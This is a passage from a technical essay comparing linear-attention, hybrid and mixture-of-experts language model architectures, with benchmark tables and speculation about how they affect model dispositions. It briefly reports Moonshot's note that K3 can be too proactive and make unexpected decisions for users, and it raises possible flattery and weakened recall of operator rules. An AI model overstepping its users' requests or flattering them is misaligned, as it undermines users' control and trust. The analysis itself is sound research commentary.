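*Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) notes that this reduces to Gated DeltaNet if all 128 rates are equal. One number $\beta_t$ still controls the strength of both erasing and writing.

Most of the decay rates in Kimi Linear, Moonshot's first model with KDA, are fast. *Systolic Linear Attention* (2026) lists time constants for the model's gates. A time constant is normally the time after which 37 percent of an entry remains, presumably measured here in tokens. The median for the base model is about 1, the 95th percentile is about 180, and only 0.6 percent of the values exceed 8,000. On that reading, most of the memory covers the last few words, and a small part holds whatever the linear layers retain from a long document.

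### MiniMax's adoption and retreat

MiniMax put linear attention into a very large model before Moonshot or Alibaba did. *MiniMax-01* (2025) describes a hybrid in which one layer in every eight uses softmax attention and the rest use lightning attention, an efficient form of the running matrix without the delta rule. In trials with models of one billion weights, MiniMax judged this hybrid better than two others that used different linear designs.

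Later that year MiniMax went back to full attention in all 62 layers of its M2 model. Sun, who led M2's pretraining, explained why in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*. The hybrid had looked as good as full attention on the tests MiniMax was using, such as MMLU for knowledge and LongBench for long texts, but at larger scale it was clearly worse at multi-hop reasoning, which requires linking facts from several places. MiniMax then built a test for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention, but Sun did not know whether this would hold in still larger models or what other weaknesses remained. Sun gave no scores for the multi-hop deficit, so outsiders can't judge its size.

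The hybrid also had engineering problems. Linear attention was much more sensitive to low-precision arithmetic, which had already caused trouble in the reinforcement learning of an earlier model, M1. It also lacked mature software for reusing the stored state when several requests begin with the same text. Sun considered these problems solvable. Comparing designs is more difficult because, according to Sun, architectures behave differently with different data and optimizers, so a test on last month's data might give the opposite result today.

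MiniMax did publish scores for another design that reduces computation, sliding-window attention, in which a layer reads only a recent stretch of text. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) compares a full-attention model with a hybrid that MiniMax converted to sliding windows late in pretraining. The two scored about the same on MMLU (85.5 for full attention and 85.6 for the hybrid). On a test of finding the most common words in a text, both scored 99 at 32,000 tokens, but at 128,000 the hybrid scored 72 and the full-attention model 90. After fine-tuning, the hybrid was better at following precise instructions on IFBench (27.2 against 23.1). On simulated customer service, where an agent has to help customers within a company's policy, the hybrid did better in the retail version (67.5 against 62.3) and much worse in the telecom version (21.0 against 32.5). The customer-service tests come closer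 to measuring disposition than most, because an agent can break a policy it is able to follow. But they also depend on skill, and with only one model of each kind, the opposite results in retail and telecom may partly reflect chance.

Sun's explanation for why the sliding windows failed is relevant to late changes to attention in general. Heads that retrieve distant text had formed early in pretraining, and further training hardly altered them. A sliding window cuts these heads off from all distant text. When DeepSeek added sparse attention late, it trained the indexer to copy the existing attention pattern, so such heads could still attend to most of the text they had attended to before.

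MiniMax has since moved to sparse attention. VentureBeat's *MiniMax teases upcoming M3 model with new sparse attention mechanism* says the M3 series departs from M2's full attention, after tests in which less compute-intensive methods had damaged multi-hop reasoning.

### Kimi Linear's comparison

MiniMax (2025) republished its explanation on October 30, 2025. On the same day, Moonshot posted *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which claimed instead that its hybrid beat full attention under fair comparison. The hybrid repeats a pattern of three KDA layers and one MLA layer, which cuts the KV cache by up to 75 percent.

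The main experiment in *Kimi Linear* is a controlled comparison at an unusually large scale. Moonshot trained each model on 1.4 trillion tokens from the same corpus, with the same optimizer and schedule. Each had 48 billion weights, of which 3 billion were active for any one token. One model used MLA in every layer, one was Kimi Linear, and one replaced KDA with Gated DeltaNet. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next (2025) and Qwen 3.5 (2026) also combine three Gated DeltaNet layers with one softmax layer, so the last of these models is a rough guide to their design too. All three then received the same fine-tuning. Some of the scores:

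| Stage | Test | Full attention (MLA) | Gated DeltaNet hybrid | Kimi Linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | MMLU (knowledge) | 71.6 | 72.2 | 73.8 |
| Pretrained | MMLU-Pro (harder knowledge) | 47.2 | 47.9 | 51.0 |
| Pretrained | GSM8K (school mathematics) | 83.7 | 81.7 | 83.9 |
| Pretrained | MATH (competition problems) | 54.7 | 54.1 | 54.7 |
| Fine-tuned | GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 57.1 | 58.6 | 62.1 |
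| Fine-tuned | AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 20.6 | 21.1 | 21.3 |
| Fine-tuned | EvalPlus (programming) | 62.6 | 62.5 | 61.0 |
| Long texts | RULER (retrieval and tracing) | 81.3 | 80.5 | 84.3 |
| Long texts | MRCR (finding one of several similar passages) | 22.6 | 23.9 | 29.6 |
| Long texts | LongBench v2 (comprehension) | 36.1 | 32.6 | 35.0 |
| Long texts | Frames (combining documents) | 60.5 | 58.7 | 58.8 |
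| Long texts | Average of eight tests | 52.2 | 51.2 | 54.5 |

Kimi Linear scored higher than full attention on 13 of 14 tests after pretraining and tied on the other. It was ahead on 10 of 12 tests after fine-tuning and on 5 of 8 long-text tests. The abstract's claim of a sizeable margin on every task is too strong, but the overall advantage is consistent.

Moonshot also ran reinforcement learning on Kimi Linear and the full-attention model, using the same mathematics problems, algorithm and settings. Both started at similar accuracy, but Kimi Linear improved faster on the training problems and on two mathematics tests that were not part of the training. A model that learns faster from reward might also pick up habits that happen to be rewarded, such as flattery, more quickly, but Moonshot measured only mathematics.

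These results call for caution because *Kimi Linear* reports one model per design at this scale, so the variation between seeds is unknown. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, found that chance alone moved benchmark accuracy by 2 to 4 percent in models with 1.3 billion weights trained on 100 billion tokens. Moonshot's models are much larger and were trained on 14 times as much text, which probably reduces the noise, but several of the gaps in the table are under one point.

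Kimi Linear's advantage on long texts also depends on leaving positional encoding out of its softmax layers, so that only the KDA layers encode the order of the text. Moonshot trained a fourth model that kept rotary encoding in the softmax layers, and it averaged 51.8 on long texts, slightly below full attention.

### How far both laboratories can be right

The two accounts describe different hybrids. MiniMax's linear layers had no delta rule, and one in eight of its layers used softmax attention, compared with one in four of Moonshot's. Moonshot's smaller trials provide some evidence that this ratio matters. With equal computation, a hybrid with three linear layers per softmax layer reached a perplexity (the exponential of the loss) of 5.65 on separate validation text. Seven linear layers per softmax layer gave 5.70, fifteen gave 5.82, and full attention gave 5.77.

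By that measure MiniMax's ratio still beats full attention, which fits Sun's account. The deficit that worried MiniMax had not shown up on general measures, which make up most of Moonshot's evidence. Frames, the test in the table that most clearly requires linking several documents, is one of the three long-text tests on which Kimi Linear trailed full attention. The gap is only 1.7 points, which is too small to confirm or rule out MiniMax's finding.

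Theory gives MiniMax some support. *Improving the Expressive Power of Hybrid Sequence Models via Multi-Hop Retrieval* (2026) studies function composition, a formal version of multi-hop reasoning in which each lookup depends on the previous result. It proves that a hybrid block with a single full-attention layer needs capacity that grows at least as fast as the square root of the problem's size, however many recurrent layers surround the attention layer. A large model has many such blocks, so the proof does not show that it must fail. Small experiments are also inconclusive. *Physics of Language Models* (2026), a later part of Allen-Zhu's series, reports that several kinds of hybrid failed to make two-hop reasoning reliable, but full transformers had also failed at it in Allen-Zhu's earlier real-text experiments.

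I would be surprised if either laboratory's result were simply wrong.

Both claims can be true if a hybrid with good linear layers and enough softmax layers performs better on average for the same training but is still weaker at chained lookups. MiniMax was choosing a design for agents that work through long sessions, where this weakness would be damaging, and it had no test it trusted to rule it out.

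### Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro

Moonshot has since used the design in a frontier model, K3, whose weights it released in July 2026. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and accepts about a million tokens. Its model card lists 69 KDA layers and 24 MLA layers. The MLA layers have an extra gate on their output and, as in Kimi Linear, no positional encoding.

SGLang, a project that makes software for running language models, puts the part of K3's cache that grows with text length at 27 kilobytes per token, against 105 if all 93 layers used MLA. For a million tokens, that comes to about 29 gigabytes instead of 112. The KDA matrices take up a fixed amount of space from the first token, so the hybrid needs more memory than an all-MLA model for texts under roughly 2,900 tokens, according to *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. K3 also limits how fast a gate can fade an entry in a KDA matrix, so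 a single token can shrink an entry to no less than 0.7 percent of its former size.

K3's results partly address the concern about scale. Its model card reports a score of 74.7 on the long-document test AA-LCR, the highest of the six models compared. A model with linear layers can evidently rank among the best on such tasks. However, nobody has trained a full-attention K3, so the score doesn't show whether the linear layers hurt performance.

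In November 2026 Moonshot released K3.1 Pro, which combines linear with sparse attention. Raschka explains in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* that it keeps K3's 69 KDA layers and replaces the 24 MLA layers with DeepSeek Sparse Attention. The MLA layers in K3 can attend to every distant token, but in K3.1 Pro a distant token that the indexer leaves out can affect the next word only through the KDA matrices and through later tokens that carry information from it.

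### What the mechanism predicts for behavior

Linear layers should be worse at exact recall and copying, because they return mixtures of stored values. Controlled experiments on small models support this. Allen-Zhu found that transformers could follow chains of links two to four times as long as linear models could. The linear models' matrices had ample room, so Allen-Zhu attributed the difference to errors that build up in compression and retrieval. The 2026 part of the series describes retrieval as an unsolved weakness of linear layers, even in texts of about 4,000 tokens.

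In a hybrid, the softmax layers can make up for linear attention's weaker recall. Kimi Linear did better than full attention on RULER and MRCR, which both depend heavily on retrieval. It is therefore reasonable to predict weaker recall in purely linear models, but not in a hybrid where one layer in four uses softmax attention.

Linear layers should be better than softmax attention at tracking a changing state, such as the current value of a variable or the contents of a list. The matrix passes from token to token, and each write can replace an old value, whereas softmax attention keeps every old value and must select the latest. Moonshot tested state tracking with 64 separate stacks, lists in which the last item added is the first removed. KDA did best, and Mamba2, which fades old entries but has no delta rule, failed. The test compared only linear designs, so it supports the delta rule but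 doesn't show an advantage over softmax attention.

One KDA update can record a variable's new value, but it cannot swap the contents of two variables. A swap requires reversing a stored direction, which would take a write strength of 2. KDA's write strength is between 0 and 1, so an update can shrink or erase a stored direction but not reverse it.

The consequence most relevant to dispositions may be a preference for recent text. In the earlier example, a company tells a model never to quote prices. In a KDA layer, the gates weaken the record of that rule as the session goes on, and the delta rule removes part of it whenever a later token has an overlapping key. A long conversation about prices may well produce such keys, so the record could weaken most in the sessions where the rule matters. The softmax layers can still retrieve the rule exactly, and training may teach the model to rely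 on them for instructions. If it doesn't, a hybrid would favor the latest request over the earliest rule more often than a full-attention model trained on the same data.

A direct test would be to give Moonshot's matched models two conflicting instructions, vary the distance between the instructions, and count how often each model follows the later one. *Kimi Linear* reports no such measurement, and the checkpoint Moonshot released is not one of the matched models, because it was trained on 5.7 trillion tokens.

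Moonshot's announcement of K3 does report one disposition: the model can be too proactive and may make unexpected decisions for the user when a request is ambiguous (Kimi, 2026). Moonshot attributes this to training that emphasized long, difficult tasks, not to the architecture, but describes no experiment that separates the two. It recommends setting explicit limits in the system prompt, which gives the operator's instructions at the start of a session. As the session grows, those instructions become the most distant text in the context, and K3 has to rely mainly on its 24 softmax layers to read them exactly.

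## Models trained on the same data with different attention

Moonshot's matched models share their data, optimizer and training schedule, but Moonshot tested them only on knowledge, reasoning and long texts. Other research groups have trained comparable sets of models, in one case with six seeds per design and in others on trillions of tokens. Models with different attention predict ordinary text in much the same way. They differ more in certain capabilities, especially finding facts in the prompt, but hardly anyone has compared their dispositions.

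### Predicting ordinary words

*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) compares small models of three architectures, each trained with six seeds: a transformer with 160 million weights, the state-space model Mamba with 130 million, and the recurrent network RWKV with 169 million. For any given seed, all three models read the same sequences of web text in the same order, so architecture was the only planned difference between them.

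Each model then assigned a probability to each of about 78,000 words in sentences that none of the models had seen. From step 80 of training onward, the log probabilities correlated at 0.93 or more between models, both between seeds of one architecture and between different architectures.

Some of this agreement comes from facts about language that any model learns early. Michaelov and colleagues compared the predictions with three simple quantities: how common a word is, how often it follows the four words before it, and how close its meaning is to that of the earlier words in the sentence. At their best fit, these quantities explained 86 to 98 percent of the variation in a model's predictions, depending on the model. After the earliest steps, they always explained at least half. The predictions of all three architectures followed word frequency first and longer word sequences later. By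 step 80, each model had read about 42 million tokens, 2 percent of its training, and two models that had learned little except word frequencies would already agree closely.

The experiment also ran for only 4,000 steps, or about 2.1 billion tokens, whereas frontier models train on tens of trillions, and it included no post-training. Michaelov and colleagues warn that other models could develop differently. They left out test sentences with capitalized words after the first, which removes most names, and sentences that a classifier rated as even slightly likely to be toxic. These exclusions are sensible in a study of word prediction, but they remove much of the text in which a tendency to refuse or to insult would show. The figure of 0.93 is a lower limit both for pairs of models with different architectures and for pairs of runs of the same architecture, so it doesn't show whether models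 differ more in the first case than in the second.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that their loss curves hardly moved when they replaced a Llama transformer with Mamba. They conclude that two models trained on the same data to the same loss should do about equally well on other tasks, so developers can choose an architecture for its efficiency. Their figures support this better for averages than for single tasks. After training on educational web text, their larger Mamba and Llama models had the same loss on that kind of text (2.90) and almost the same loss on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense (3.01 and 3.02). On the school science questions of ARC-Easy, however, Mamba's loss was 5.27 and Llama's was 5.73. Mamba led by a similar margin in a slightly smaller pair. After training on C4, a more general web corpus, Llama had the lower loss on ARC-Easy at both sizes, by 0.09 and 0.33.

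These gaps are modest, and each comes from a single pair of checkpoints, but they fit the remark by Sun of MiniMax that architectures behave differently with different data. If Sun is right, an architecture's effect on a task may depend on the text the model was trained on.

The models in that study trained on passages of at most about 3,000 tokens and were tested on short questions, so the results offer little evidence about long prompts. There is even less evidence about optimizers, because the Adam runs failed and Mayilvahanan and colleagues could compare only different settings of AdamW: two step sizes, two schedules for changing the step size during training, and two strengths of weight decay, which pulls weights toward zero.

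### How a high average can hide a difference

A correlation of 0.93 sounds like near-identity, but it leaves room for large differences on single words. Suppose the log-probabilities from two models have the same mean and the same standard deviation $\sigma$ across a set of words. Their correlation is then

$$r = 1 - \frac{D}{2\sigma^2}$$

where $D$ is the average squared difference between the two models' log-probabilities for the same word. The spread $\sigma$ tends to be large, because any text mixes words that are nearly certain with words that nobody could guess. Dividing by this large spread makes a given difference between the models look small.

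If $\sigma = 3$ in natural-log units, for example, a correlation of 0.93 allows a typical difference of about 1.1, or a factor of three in probability. One model could assign a word a probability of 20 percent where the other assigns it 60 percent.

A threefold difference in a word's probability matters little for most words, but a good deal at the few points that determine the direction of an answer. Suppose a model can begin its reply to a doubtful request with "Sorry" or "Sure". If the probability of "Sorry" rises from 20 to 60 percent, the model refuses three times as often. The first word also becomes part of the text that the model continues, so two models that start differently will diverge further. Tests of word prediction don't measure this effect because they give both models the same human-written text before each prediction.

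Rare differences are even easier to overlook. If two models agree exactly on 999 words out of 1,000 and differ on the remaining word by 5 in log-probability, a factor of about 150, then with the same spread, $D$ is 0.025 and the correlation is 0.9986. The correlation would be just as high if that word decided whether a model helps with a dangerous request. In a service that handles a million requests a day, a one-in-a-thousand difference would occur about 1,000 times a day.

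Average loss and average benchmark scores both fail to reveal rare differences between models. A test can reveal such a difference only if it concentrates on the cases where the difference occurs.

### Finding a fact in the prompt

The 2026 part of Allen-Zhu's *Physics of Language Models* describes 64 training runs of models with 1.3 to 8 billion weights, each trained on 1 or 2 trillion tokens of filtered web text. Some of the models are Llama transformers. The others have only linear layers, of three types: Mamba2, gated linear attention (a running matrix whose entries fade) and an improved Gated DeltaNet, which adds the delta rule. Half of the runs include Canon layers, small additions that mix each token with the three before it.

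Allen-Zhu trained models of the same size on the same data, in the same order and from the same seed. Training a model with 8 billion weights cost roughly $100,000, so Allen-Zhu did not repeat runs with new seeds and instead trained each configuration at two or three learning rates. This gives some idea of how stable a result is but does not directly measure the variation between seeds.

On 13 standard tests of knowledge and common sense, the designs scored almost the same. Among the models with 8 billion weights and no Canon layers, the transformer averaged 66.9, Mamba2 67.3, gated linear attention 67.6 and Gated DeltaNet 68.0. With Canon layers, gated linear attention and Gated DeltaNet became even closer, although they update their memory by different rules. Their averages differed by at most 0.3 points at every size, and their training losses nearly coincided, including their small rises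 and falls.

Allen-Zhu also gave the models a much simpler task, which was to repeat one of five people's birth years stated in the prompt. With nothing else in the prompt, every configuration answered at least 99.1 percent of the questions correctly. Allen-Zhu then inserted unrelated Wikipedia text between the statements. With 500 tokens of this text, all the transformers scored 99.5 percent or above. The linear models with 8 billion weights scored between 94.9 and 98.2 percent, and the weakest linear model with 1.3 billion weights scored 72.5 percent. With 2,000 tokens, the best large linear model scored 68.2 percent, while both large transformers stayed above 97 percent. With 4,000 tokens, the best large linear model scored 50.2 percent, and the large transformer with Canon layers scored 94.6 percent.

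The linear models failed despite having enough memory and at least as much practice with long passages as the transformers. In the largest linear models, each layer's memory holds about a million numbers, far more than five birth years require. The smaller ones trained on passages of 12,000 or 16,000 tokens, while the transformers trained on passages of about 4,000. Allen-Zhu suggests that linear models learn this skill slowly and does not rule out that much longer training or better data would fix the problem.

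The needle-in-a-haystack test, a popular test of the same skill, does not reveal the weakness. The model has to find one odd sentence, such as a statement about a "special magic number", in a longer text. At 500 tokens, every configuration scored at least 99.4 percent. The odd sentence differs so much from its surroundings that a model can easily learn to keep it, whereas a birth year looks like any other detail in a biography.

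In the earlier example, the company's rule against quoting prices is also an ordinary sentence. A purely linear model could pass the needle test and still fail to recall the rule after a few pages. The large models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and MiniMax are less likely to fail this way because they all keep some form of softmax attention. Allen-Zhu proposes that hybrids depend on their softmax layers to recall anything more than a few hundred tokens back, but the 64 runs include no hybrids that would test this.

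Equal scores can also mean that a test is too hard. Allen-Zhu's two-hop question gives the birth years of three people, matches three other people to them by shared birth year, and asks for the birth year of someone in the second group. Guessing among the three years would be right a third of the time, and almost every model scored within 5 percentage points of that. Only the large transformers did better, at about 50 percent. The other models tied because they had barely begun to learn the skill, so their scores are not evidence of which design would learn it best. Tests of disposition can have the same problem. All 64 models are base models, without post-training, and have had little reason to learn to refuse, so two of them could tie on a refusal test because neither had learned to do it.

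### Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid

*Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares two models, Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid, after post-training as well. Olmo 3 is a transformer with 7 billion weights from the Allen Institute for AI, an American research institute that publishes its training data and code. Three of every four layers in Olmo 3 attend only to the latest 4,096 tokens. Olmo Hybrid replaces these layers with Gated DeltaNet and keeps softmax attention in the rest, the same ratio as in Qwen's hybrids. It also doubles the maximum write strength to 2, so that one update can reverse a stored direction.

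During a pretraining run of 6 trillion tokens, the hybrid reached Olmo 3's accuracy on the knowledge test MMLU with 49 percent fewer tokens, and Olmo 3's loss on web text with 35 percent fewer.

The two models also differ in ways other than attention. Olmo Hybrid trained on an improved text mixture that the institute had developed for its 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 model. It used a different step-size schedule and has 7.0 billion weights, compared with 6.8 billion for the smaller Olmo 3. In mid-training, a later stage on selected data, it received more strictly filtered text in batches twice as large, and Merrill and colleagues merged the results of two runs. The change of data is the most serious difference, because data affected the loss curves of Mayilvahanan and colleagues much more than architecture did. However, Merrill and colleagues also tried the old mixture and saw similar trends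 early in training.

They also compared smaller models trained with identical data and optimizer settings. At 1 billion weights, the hybrid needed 0.669 bits per byte to predict the answers to questions on mathematics, code and general knowledge. The transformer needed 0.682, a model with only Gated DeltaNet layers 0.677, and one with only Mamba2 layers 0.718. The hybrid's architecture therefore probably explains some of its advantage, although these models differed somewhat in size. Part of the 49 percent saving may still be due to the better data.

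The results on long texts depend on how developers extend a model to them. After pretraining on shorter passages, Olmo 3 used a method called YaRN, which rescales the rotary encoding of positions to fit longer ones. Merrill and colleagues tried YaRN on the hybrid too, and also DroPE, which removes the rotary encoding. These are the scores on the retrieval test RULER:

| Model | Method | 4,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
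|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | YaRN | 95.8 | 83.2 | 70.9 |
| Olmo Hybrid | YaRN | 92.8 | 90.0 | 76.9 |
| Olmo Hybrid | DroPE | 92.2 | 88.4 | 85.0 |

At 64,000 tokens, the hybrid leads by 14.1 points, but by only 6.0 when both models use YaRN. In a separate evaluation by the same group, Olmo 3 scored 67.8 at this length, so the measurement can vary by about 3 points.

Only a quarter of Olmo 3's layers have full attention, and the rest use sliding windows that cover the latest 4,096 tokens. The hybrid's advantage at 64,000 tokens therefore shows that linear layers handle long texts better than sliding windows do, but not that they handle them better than full attention does. At 4,000 tokens, where every layer of Olmo 3 can attend to the whole text, Olmo 3 is ahead by 3 points, which hints that full attention is better.

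Both models then went through three stages of post-training. They learned first from long worked solutions, then from direct answers, and finally from pairs of answers in which one was marked as better. The last stage, direct preference optimization (DPO), makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. Both models used the same data in the last two stages. In the first stage, Olmo Hybrid also received examples of tool use, which added about 5 percent more text.

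| Test | Olmo 3 before DPO | Olmo Hybrid before DPO | Olmo 3 after DPO | Olmo Hybrid after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 67.1 | 71.9 | 69.1 | 73.6 |
| BBH (varied reasoning) | 51.0 | 47.3 | 69.3 | 57.3 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 65.1 | 66.7 | 79.6 | 72.9 |
| AIME 2025 (harder competition problems) | 7.2 | 8.8 | 20.4 | 10.2 |
| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 81.7 | 81.5 | 82.0 | 80.5 |
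| IFBench (less familiar instructions) | 27.4 | 29.0 | 29.3 | 33.3 |
| AlpacaEval (answers that a judge prefers) | 21.8 | 25.6 | 43.3 | 56.3 |

The hybrid kept its lead in knowledge but ended well behind in extended reasoning. Most of that deficit arose in the last stage, DPO. Before it, the models were within 2 points of each other on both mathematics tests. Training on the same preference data then raised Olmo 3's AIME 2025 score by 13.2 points and the hybrid's by only 1.4. On AlpacaEval, where a language model judges answer quality, the hybrid gained 30.7 points, compared with 21.5 for Olmo 3.

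Of the results from these comparisons, this one comes closest to a difference in disposition. The hybrid might have learned to write answers that please a judge while working less thoroughly through hard problems. Comparing the lengths of the two models' solutions would help test this explanation. AlpacaEval alone cannot test it, because a judge may reward an answer for being correct and clear or merely for being agreeable. Results on the two tests of instruction following are mixed, with Olmo 3 ahead by 1.5 points on IFEval and the hybrid ahead by 4.0 on IFBench.

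Nathan Lambert, who led the post-training, and his colleagues suspect that the post-training data caused the gap. The institute had developed this post-training for Olmo 3, and much of the data comes from stronger "teacher" models whose answers the new model learns to imitate. Other researchers have found that a stronger teacher does not always produce a better student, and the best teacher may depend on the student. If so, new post-training data suited to the hybrid could close the gap. Lambert and his colleagues also note that the different method for long texts may have contributed.

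The software that runs the model is another possible cause. The hybrid's scores dropped sharply unless Merrill and colleagues switched off two optimizations that speed up text generation. They suspect that small rounding errors add up as the running matrix passes from token to token. When they stored the matrix at higher precision, they could turn one of the optimizations back on and still get similar scores. MiniMax had found the same sensitivity to low precision in its own linear layers. Anyone comparing a hybrid's behavior with a transformer's therefore has to check that the software isn't causing the difference.

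Each Olmo model was trained only once, so chance may also contribute to differences between them. Merrill and colleagues state that they have not considered what the hybrid design means for safety, and they leave tests of safety behavior to future work. Such tests would be easy to run, since the weights of both models are public. Because the models' training differed, a large gap in refusal or flattery would still need to be confirmed in a more closely matched comparison. If the gap were small, the two designs would at least have produced similar dispositions from nearly the same training recipe.

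### Refusal inside different architectures

Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, studied a disposition directly by asking whether models of different design represent refusal internally in the same way. They used released models that do not share training data, from four families: transformers (mainly Llama-3.1 and Mistral), state-space models (mainly Falcon-Mamba), the recurrent RWKV-6, and Zamba2, a hybrid of Mamba layers and attention.

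The models largely shared a representation of harmful requests. A detector based on Llama's internal activity worked about as well on Falcon-Mamba as one built for Falcon-Mamba. On categories of request that neither detector had trained on, both averaged 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the hardest category, they scored 0.75 and 0.78. Bosco and Srinivasan also found that changing the shared signal changed how often the models refused, so the signal helps cause refusals. The evidence for this was strongest for the pure state-space models and the Mamba layers of Zamba2. It was weaker for RWKV-6, where a random change also had a considerable effect, and inconclusive for Zamba2's attention layers.

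The models differ in data and post-training as well as in architecture, so identical training text does not explain the similarity. However, developers may still use similar datasets to teach refusal, and some train on answers from other companies' models. The study therefore cannot separate the effect of similar training from a tendency of all architectures to settle on the same solution. It also includes only one RWKV-6 model and one Zamba2 model, so their weaker results may be due to those particular models rather than their designs.

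Models with a shared representation can also differ in how readily they refuse. In tests of unmodified models on plain harmful requests, the transformers Llama-3.1 and Mistral gave unsafe answers to 2.5 percent and 26.5 percent of requests. The state-space models Falcon-Mamba and its successor, Falcon3-Mamba, did so for 10.5 percent and 0 percent. Models from the same family thus differed by as much as 24 percentage points, while Llama-3.1 and Falcon3-Mamba, which have no attention mechanism in common, differed by only 2.5.

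## Mixtures of many small experts

Chinese laboratories have redesigned both attention and the feed-forward layer, which processes each token separately. A mixture of experts (MoE) replaces one large feed-forward network with many small ones, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. A model can then have far more weights than it uses for any one token. For example, Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights and uses 104 billion per token.

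The router in a mixture-of-experts model learns from the same loss as the rest of the network, so specialization may change where the model computes a behavior without changing the behavior. For example, one expert might specialize in refusing requests and another in agreeing with the user, but the model might still develop the same dispositions as a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token.

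### How a layer routes a token

The router holds one list of numbers, $r_e$, for each expert $e$. It compares the token's state $x$ with each list to give every expert a score, then keeps the $K$ experts with the highest scores. The layer runs only those experts, weights their outputs by score and adds them up:

$$s_e = \sigma(r_e \cdot x), \qquad g_e = \frac{s_e}{\sum_{j \in \text{top } K} s_j}, \qquad y = \sum_{e \in \text{top } K} g_e\, F_e(x)$$

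Here $F_e$ is the expert's small network and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1. Suppose a layer has four experts with scores of 0.8, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1 and keeps the top two. It runs the first and third with weights of 0.57 and 0.43 and skips the other two. The next token may go to a different pair. DeepSeek-V3 has 58 such layers and selects 8 experts in each, so every token passes through 464 selected experts.

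Nobody assigns subjects to the experts, despite their name. The router learns through the weights $g_e$, which affect the loss at the rate

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial g_e} = \nabla_y L \cdot F_e(x)$$

Because the weights must add up to one, training raises the scores of the chosen experts that help the prediction most and lowers those of the other chosen experts. During pretraining, the router therefore learns about honesty and refusal only as the rest of the model does, from text in which people are honest or refuse.

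### Finer experts and shared experts

Most current Chinese designs follow DeepSeekMoE, which DeepSeek introduced in 2024 with two changes to earlier mixtures. The first was to split the experts more finely. A layer that selects 2 of 8 experts has 28 possible pairs. Cutting each expert into four smaller ones and selecting 8 of 32 keeps the number of weights and the amount of computation the same, but raises the number of possible sets to about 10.5 million. DeepSeek-V3 selects 8 of 256, which gives about $4 \times 10^{14}$ sets, and K3 selects 16 of 896, which gives about $7 \times 10^{33}$. V3 cannot use every set because it limits how many machines a token's experts may occupy. V4 dropped this limit.

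These counts overstate the variety. The layer's output is a weighted sum of expert outputs, and each expert computes the same function of the token regardless of which other experts the router selects. A V3 layer has 256 learned functions to combine, and many of the combinations may give similar results.

DeepSeek's second change was to keep one or more shared experts active for every token. All text requires some of the same processing, such as basic grammar, and without a shared expert, each routed expert would have to learn it separately. A tendency that applies to every subject, such as a formal tone, could also be encoded partly in the shared experts.

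In the table below, the figures for DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 come from Moonshot's report *Kimi K2* (2025). The V4 figures come from *DeepSeek-V4*, the K3 figures from Kimi's model card, and the MiniMax M3 figures from NVIDIA.

| Model | Total weights | Active per token | Experts per layer | Selected per token | Share selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 256 | 8 | 3.1% |
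| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 256 | 6 | 2.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 384 | 6 | 1.6% |
| Kimi K2 | 1.04 trillion | 32.6 billion | 384 | 8 | 2.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 896 | 16 | 1.8% |
| MiniMax M3 | 428 billion | 22 billion | 128 | 4 | 3.1% |

The DeepSeek models and K2 also have one shared expert per layer, and K3 has two. In December 2026, MiniMax unveiled M4, a much larger successor to M3. According to Mediasat's *MiniMax Unveils M4 AI Model Built for Huawei Chips, Not Nvidia* (2026), M4 is also a mixture of experts and uses 66 billion of its 2.74 trillion weights per token.

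The experts hold nearly all of a model's weights. In K2, each expert consists of three matrices of 7,168 by 2,048 weights, about 44 million in total. The model has 60 expert layers, each with 384 routed experts and one shared expert, and together these experts hold about 1.02 trillion of its 1.04 trillion weights.

K3 reduces the resources each routed expert needs by shrinking the token's state from 7,168 numbers to 3,584 before the expert processes it. *LatentMoE* (2026) describes this method and uses the saved resources to add experts. Halving the state makes room for twice as many experts in total and twice as many per token. K3's shared experts still receive the full state.

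### Load balancing

Without correction, a few experts would process most of the tokens. An expert that scores slightly higher early in training receives more tokens, improves faster and then scores higher still, while others get little training. Uneven loads also waste hardware, because laboratories spread the experts over many chips and the whole layer has to wait for the busiest chip. Designs differ most in how they correct this imbalance, and the choice could affect what each expert learns.

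The older method adds a term to the training loss:

$$L_{\text{balance}} = \alpha \sum_e f_e\, p_e$$

For a given stretch of text, $f_e$ is the fraction of assignments that went to expert $e$, and $p_e$ is the average share of the total score that the router gave it. Suppose four experts have $f_e$ values of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and each expert's $p_e$ equals its $f_e$. The sum of $f_e p_e$ is 0.30, compared with 0.25 if all four experts were equal. Training reduces the term mainly by lowering the scores of the busiest experts.

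This method directly rewards even loads, which can conflict with good predictions. Su (2026), in *MoE World Tour*, explains that a large $\alpha$ interferes with the main loss and a small one balances the experts poorly. Su also warns of unknown side effects, because the added term's gradient is only an approximation. The selection jumps from one expert to another, so it has no useful gradient.

The added term's effect on specialization depends on the text over which it measures load. If it measures each document separately, it discourages an expert from specializing in chemistry, because a chemistry paper would overload that expert. In a 4,096-token document, perfect balance would give each of V3's 256 experts 128 assignments, whatever the subject. If the term covers a large batch of mixed documents, an expert can process most of the chemistry text as long as it processes little of the other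 text.

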